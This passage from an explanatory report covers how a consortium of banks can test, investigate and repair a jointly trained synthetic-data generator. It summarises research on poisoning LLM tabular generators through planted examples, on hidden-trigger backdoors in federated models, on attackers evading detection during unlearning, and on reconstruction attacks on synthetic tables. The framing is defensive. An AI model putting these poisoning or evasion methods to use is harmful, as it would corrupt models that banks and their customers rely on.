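The number of real frauds usually limits the precision. If the reference share comes from only 100 confirmed frauds, its standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the gap is only two standard errors however many records the generator produces. With millions of real and generated records, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the banks should also agree on how large a difference they will tolerate, say three percentage points.

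### Choosing what to test

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of columns:

| Columns | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 |

The problem with running many tests is false alarms, not computing time. If five banks each test 190 pairs at the usual 5 percent level, a perfect generator will set off about 48 false alarms. Dividing the 5 percent by the 950 tests reduces this to one false alarm in twenty releases, but a gap must then exceed about four standard errors to be flagged. With 2,000 generated frauds, the banks could no longer detect gaps below 4.4 percentage points.

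It is better to test fewer pairs strictly. If two of the 20 columns are labels, one for fraud and one for loan default, the 37 pairs that contain at least one of them should come first, followed by the pairs that the banks' existing detectors rely on most. The coordinator can randomly sample the other pairs after training, so that an attacker can't know in advance which ones are safe to alter. If every release tests a random fifth of these other pairs, one with a lasting fault has a 67 percent chance of being tested at least once in five releases.

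Whole-table measures are a poor substitute for these targeted tests. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) prompted language models with 80 example records and had them generate 5,000 more. An attacker who controlled some of the examples used them to associate a group of people with an outcome. The experiment involved no federation or training, but detecting the change afterwards is the same problem.

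On Compas, a table of US criminal defendants, the attack hardly affected overall usefulness. When the attacker controlled 60 percent of the examples given to Mistral-7B, the F1 score of a classifier trained on the output rose from 0.52 to 0.55. But the gap between African-Americans and everyone else in the classifier's predictions grew from 5 to 35 percentage points. On census records generated by Qwen-70B, the error in the relation between the attacked columns rose from 0.081 to 0.233, while the average error over pairs of the other columns rose only from 0.108 to 0.116. Single-column distances also got worse. Recasens and colleagues argue that victims with only 80 records have no data for comparison, but banks do.

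Checking columns in pairs can also miss a change. In another experiment, the example records gave high incomes more often to Black women and white men, and less often to white women and Black men. The language model reproduced this pattern, which would not show up when looking at income by gender alone or by race alone. In a bank's data, a similar pattern might involve new payees, night-time payments and fraud. If every set of three columns must include the fraud label, 20 columns give a manageable 171 sets to test instead of 1,140.

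The team also tried filtering out suspicious examples with an isolation forest, the outlier detector that FedDetect uses. On the census records, the filter removed 94 percent of the attacker's examples, but also 44 percent of the honest ones.

### Rare patterns and the smallest bank

A perfect generator would produce X about 200 times in a million records, with a standard deviation of 14. Even with a perfect generator, a sample of 10,000 records would contain no examples of X 14 percent of the time, so this step needs a large sample. Someone should also check that the generated examples vary, because 200 near-copies of three real accounts would match the expected count but teach a detector very little.

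Step 4 should produce a separate score for every bank. Suppose a detector trained on generated records finds 80 percent of the frauds at banks A to D and none at E. If E is very small, the average weighted by bank size could still be 79.2 percent. The simple average is 64 percent, but it would be the same if the detector found 64 percent of the frauds at every bank. The pass mark should therefore apply to the lowest score.

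Each bank also needs a baseline score from a detector trained on its own real records, because some data are hard to predict. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, classifiers trained on real records had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on one data set and 0.59 on another. It also helps to try more than one kind of detector. In one comparison by Recasens and colleagues, the attack widened the gap between groups for three kinds of classifier and narrowed it for a fourth.

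The banks don't have to share test records for any of this. The coordinator sends everyone the same generated table and test program. Each bank runs the program on its own records and returns four counts: frauds caught, frauds missed, false alarms and legitimate payments passed. If small counts could identify customers, the bank can round them or report only whether it passed. Adding up the counts with secure aggregation would hide E in the average again. Adding up the passes works better, because the banks can see from a total of four out of five that one of them has a problem, but not which one.

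The generator may score well at a poisoned bank, because that bank's test records contain the same false labels as its training records. If the generator works well at D and badly at the other four banks, D is the bank to investigate. The generator could also work well only at A without any poisoning, since A has most of the weight. If it fails only at E, the more likely explanation is that E's patterns were lost in training.

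### What the generated records disclose

The last step is to check what an outsider could learn about real customers from the generated table. In a reconstruction attack, someone who knows a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, uses the table to guess the rest. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, compared 14 such attacks on 13 ways of releasing data, all with central training. The choice of generator mattered much more than the choice of attack, and an ordinary random forest did almost as well as the best attack.

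A correct guess doesn't have to mean that the generator leaked anything. If most surgeons earn a lot, a faithful table will let anyone guess a surgeon's income, including that of a surgeon who was never in the data. So Golob and colleagues ran each attack twice, on people in the training data and on people outside it, and took the difference as a measure of memorisation. For guessing whether someone's income is high, with 1,000 training records, the scores were:

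| Generator | In the training data | Outside it | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (column by column) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST (noisy counts, budget of 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

The diffusion model clearly memorised people's records. In a larger test, it also exposed the most unusual tenth of records 3.4 times as much as the rest. This is a problem for banks that choose a diffusion model because it can learn complicated rare patterns. More data helps. On a table of health records, the random forest's score against the diffusion model fell from 75.1 to 47.7 as the training data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records. But Bank E's 2,000 examples of X are still a small group, however much other data the model is trained on.

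Differential privacy reduced reconstruction, but only at fairly strict settings. On the census data, raising the privacy budget from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the average by at most 3.4 points. Beyond a budget of about 10, the limits of what the generator could represent constrained the attacks more than the added noise did.

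Many audits rely on membership inference instead, which tests whether a certain record was in the training data. In the tests by Zuo and colleagues, success rates stayed between 41 and 55 percent, near the 50 percent of guessing, for generators with and without privacy noise. These rates probably reveal little about the generators, because the attack most often gave the same answer for every table. Golob and colleagues found that membership and reconstruction attacks gave conflicting results for about a third of the people in the training data. The banks should run both attacks and report results for unusual customers separately.

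PEG-Tab reduces one kind of leak by repairing or rejecting generated rows that are too close to real ones. It cut near-copies from 7.8 to 2.7 percent of rows and exact copies to zero, but didn't measurably reduce membership inference. It also needs the full private training table, which no single party in a federation has. Each bank could compare the generated rows with its own customers' data, but asking the coordinator to delete a row would reveal that the row resembles a real customer's.

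### Finding the round and the bank

When a test fails, the banks need a record of how the generator was trained. The coordinator should save the shared model after every round, along with each bank's update, the weight given to that update and the software version. Each bank signs its updates with a cryptographic key, so that it can't later deny having sent one and the coordinator can't swap it for another. At 13 megabytes for each model or update, the log for five banks reaches 78 gigabytes after 1,000 rounds. Because updates can reveal customer records, opening the log should require two keys held by different organisations.

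The coordinator first runs the failed test on older versions of the model. If the score changed once and stayed bad, a binary search finds the round among 1,000 in about ten tests. The coordinator can then recompute that round's average five times, leaving out a different bank each time, and test the results. This takes no new training and works for a sudden attack, but a bank that shifts the model slightly in every round won't stand out in any single round.

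For slow attacks, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, add up each participant's influence over many saved rounds. They start from one input $x$ that the finished model gets wrong and calculate, apart from scaling factors,

$$s_i=-\sum_t \nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)\cdot\Delta_{i,t},$$

where $\ell$ is low when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A positive score means that the participant's updates pushed the model towards that answer. Honest participants with many examples of the same label also score high, so the method computes a second score on an unrelated input with that label. Attackers should score high on the first and low on the second.

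In tests with image and text classifiers, the method correctly classified 95 to 100 percent of participants as honest or malicious when it used both scores. The tests usually had 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious. With the first score alone, the method typically flagged 10 to 13 percent of the honest participants as malicious. The log doesn't have to be complete, since ten saved rounds were enough for 97 percent accuracy in one test.

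Banks could do the same with a diffusion generator by using its loss on the faulty records, though nobody seems to have tried this. Five banks are too few for the clustering step. An honest bank E would score like an attacker, high on X and low on ordinary fraud, so the banks would still need an audit.

Retraining without one bank at a time gives more direct evidence but requires five more trainings. The coordinator needs to repeat each one with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data also differ. If the fault disappears only when D is absent, it came from D. As with contribution scores, this fails if two banks have the same faulty data, and the coordinator then has to leave out each of the ten possible pairs in turn.

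A suspect's updates over many rounds can also reveal an attack, but published methods look for opposite signs. FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and flags those that don't fit. When Jia and colleagues tested it on participants with different data, it classified 96 percent of them correctly in one attack on digits. In another attack, on three sets of images, it misclassified every participant. It also can't detect altered records, since a bank that trains normally on false data sends consistent updates. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looks for consistency instead, because poisoned records made by a GAN tend to be consistent. With five banks, it may be more useful for an investigator to check whether a change in a bank's updates coincides with a new data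 supplier, a system migration or a real change in its business.

Secure aggregation makes most of this impossible. The log then holds only masked updates and their sum, so the banks can find the round but can't calculate influence or study one bank's history. They can still retrain without each bank in turn, but an attacker who knows about the investigation may send honest updates during the rerun. Repeating a round from the same starting point without D also reveals D's update, which is the difference between the two sums.

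A better arrangement is for each bank to keep its own updates and masks sealed and give the coordinator a hash of them each round. If a test fails, an auditor can unseal the updates and masks, check them against the hashes and confirm that they add up to the recorded sums.

### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Rollback restores a version of the generator saved before the fault. It takes minutes, but the banks lose everything the generator has learned since then. If D's records were false from the first round, no useful clean version exists.

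Retraining from scratch without the false data is the most reliable repair. Usually the banks don't have to drop D. If an employee forged 5,000 of D's 900,000 records, D can delete those and rejoin the training.

Federated unlearning is meant to remove a participant's influence without retraining the model from scratch. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, keeps a running total of every participant's updates and subtracts an attacker's share from the shared model. Simple subtraction can badly overcorrect. Suppose the right value of a parameter is 0, and in every round the attacker adds 1 while the honest banks move the parameter halfway back to 0. After ten rounds it is at 2.0, because the honest banks have already undone most of the damage. Subtracting the attacker's total of 10 gives −8. Ten more rounds of honest training would bring it back to −0.01, so subtraction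 only works if enough honest training follows.

Replaying the honest banks' old updates without the attacker's fails for a related reason. The banks calculated those updates for a model that the attack had already changed. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, tried this with a classifier of handwritten digits and got an error rate of 90 percent, no better than guessing, compared with 5 percent for retraining.

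Better methods correct the old updates or add new training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, compared four of them on digits, with six attackers among 20 participants. The attackers either sabotaged the whole classifier or planted a hidden trigger:

| Repair | Needs from the log | Accuracy after sabotage | Accuracy after trigger attack | Trigger still works | Seconds (sabotage) |
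|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining | Nothing | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.3% | 406 |
| FedRecover | Past models and updates | 92.7 | 90.4 | 0.5% | 790 |
| FedEraser | Past updates | 95.3 | 91.8 | 1.1% | 490 |
| Crab | Selected rounds | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.8% | 376 |
| FAUN | Attackers' last ten updates | 96.3 | 97.3 | 0.5% | 124 |

FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than retraining and gave worse results. FAUN, the team's own method, was about three times as fast as retraining and almost as accurate. It averages an attacker's recent updates and uses a small clean data set to find the most harmful variation on them. It then subtracts the result for ten rounds while the honest participants keep training. Banks would need clean payment data to use FAUN, and it was tested on a classifier, not a generative model.

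Some methods suit special cases. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) reverses a new update from the departing participant, so it needs that participant's cooperation and would be a poor choice for an expelled bank. *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) flips the sign of model parameters and then trains again. It needs neither a log nor the removed data, so it is worth considering after secure aggregation.

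Unlearning also has security problems. Wang and colleagues showed that undetected attackers can send updates during the repair that keep the model close to the poisoned one. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) points out that participants can hardly verify whether the unwanted influence is gone. Five banks with a network of 3 million parameters should retrain instead, and go back to an older version in the meantime. Unlearning makes more sense for a large language model, which might cost too much to retrain fully.

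### Records that have already left

These repairs do not change the synthetic records the banks have already generated. The files may be on test systems or with software suppliers, and detectors trained on them will keep making the same mistakes. Every file should therefore carry the version number of its generator, and every bank should keep a list of each file's recipients and the models the bank trained on it. After a recall, the recipients delete the file and the banks retrain those models.

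Sometimes a bank can correct a file instead. If half of the generated frauds go to new payees and the right share is 60 percent, the bank can fix the share by randomly deleting a third of the frauds that go to known payees. Other columns related to the payee may still be wrong, so the corrected file has to pass the acceptance test again. If a file discloses real customers, recalling it doesn't protect them from anyone who has already studied a copy.

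Synthetic records can also bring the fault back. If bank C has added faulty synthetic records to its training data, the retrained generator will learn from them even if the bank that caused the fault is excluded. Banks should keep synthetic records, which are easy to find by their version number, out of federated training.

### What the agreement should settle beforehand

The consortium agreement should fix the testing rules before training starts, because once a test has failed, every bank stands to gain from interpreting them in a particular way. It should list the tests, pass marks and sample sizes, and specify that a failure at one bank stops the release for all. To prevent a bank from blocking releases with invented failures, each bank should deposit a hash of its test records before training, and an auditor should be able to rerun the test.

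The agreement also has to specify who keeps the log, who can open it, and when the coordinator deletes it. The log should last at least as long as anyone uses the generator or its output. Losing sealed updates should count as a breach, or a guilty bank could escape blame by losing them. A bank under investigation shouldn't vote on opening the log, but it should see the evidence and have a fixed time to answer, perhaps two weeks, while the others use an older version of the generator.

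Somebody has to pay for retraining. If the bank that caused a fault always pays, banks will hesitate to report their own break-ins. A shared fund for faults that a bank reports promptly, with full liability for those it hides, would encourage banks to report early. The agreement should also specify whether an honest bank's influence stays in the generator after it leaves, and whether the other banks may go on using records that resemble its customers.
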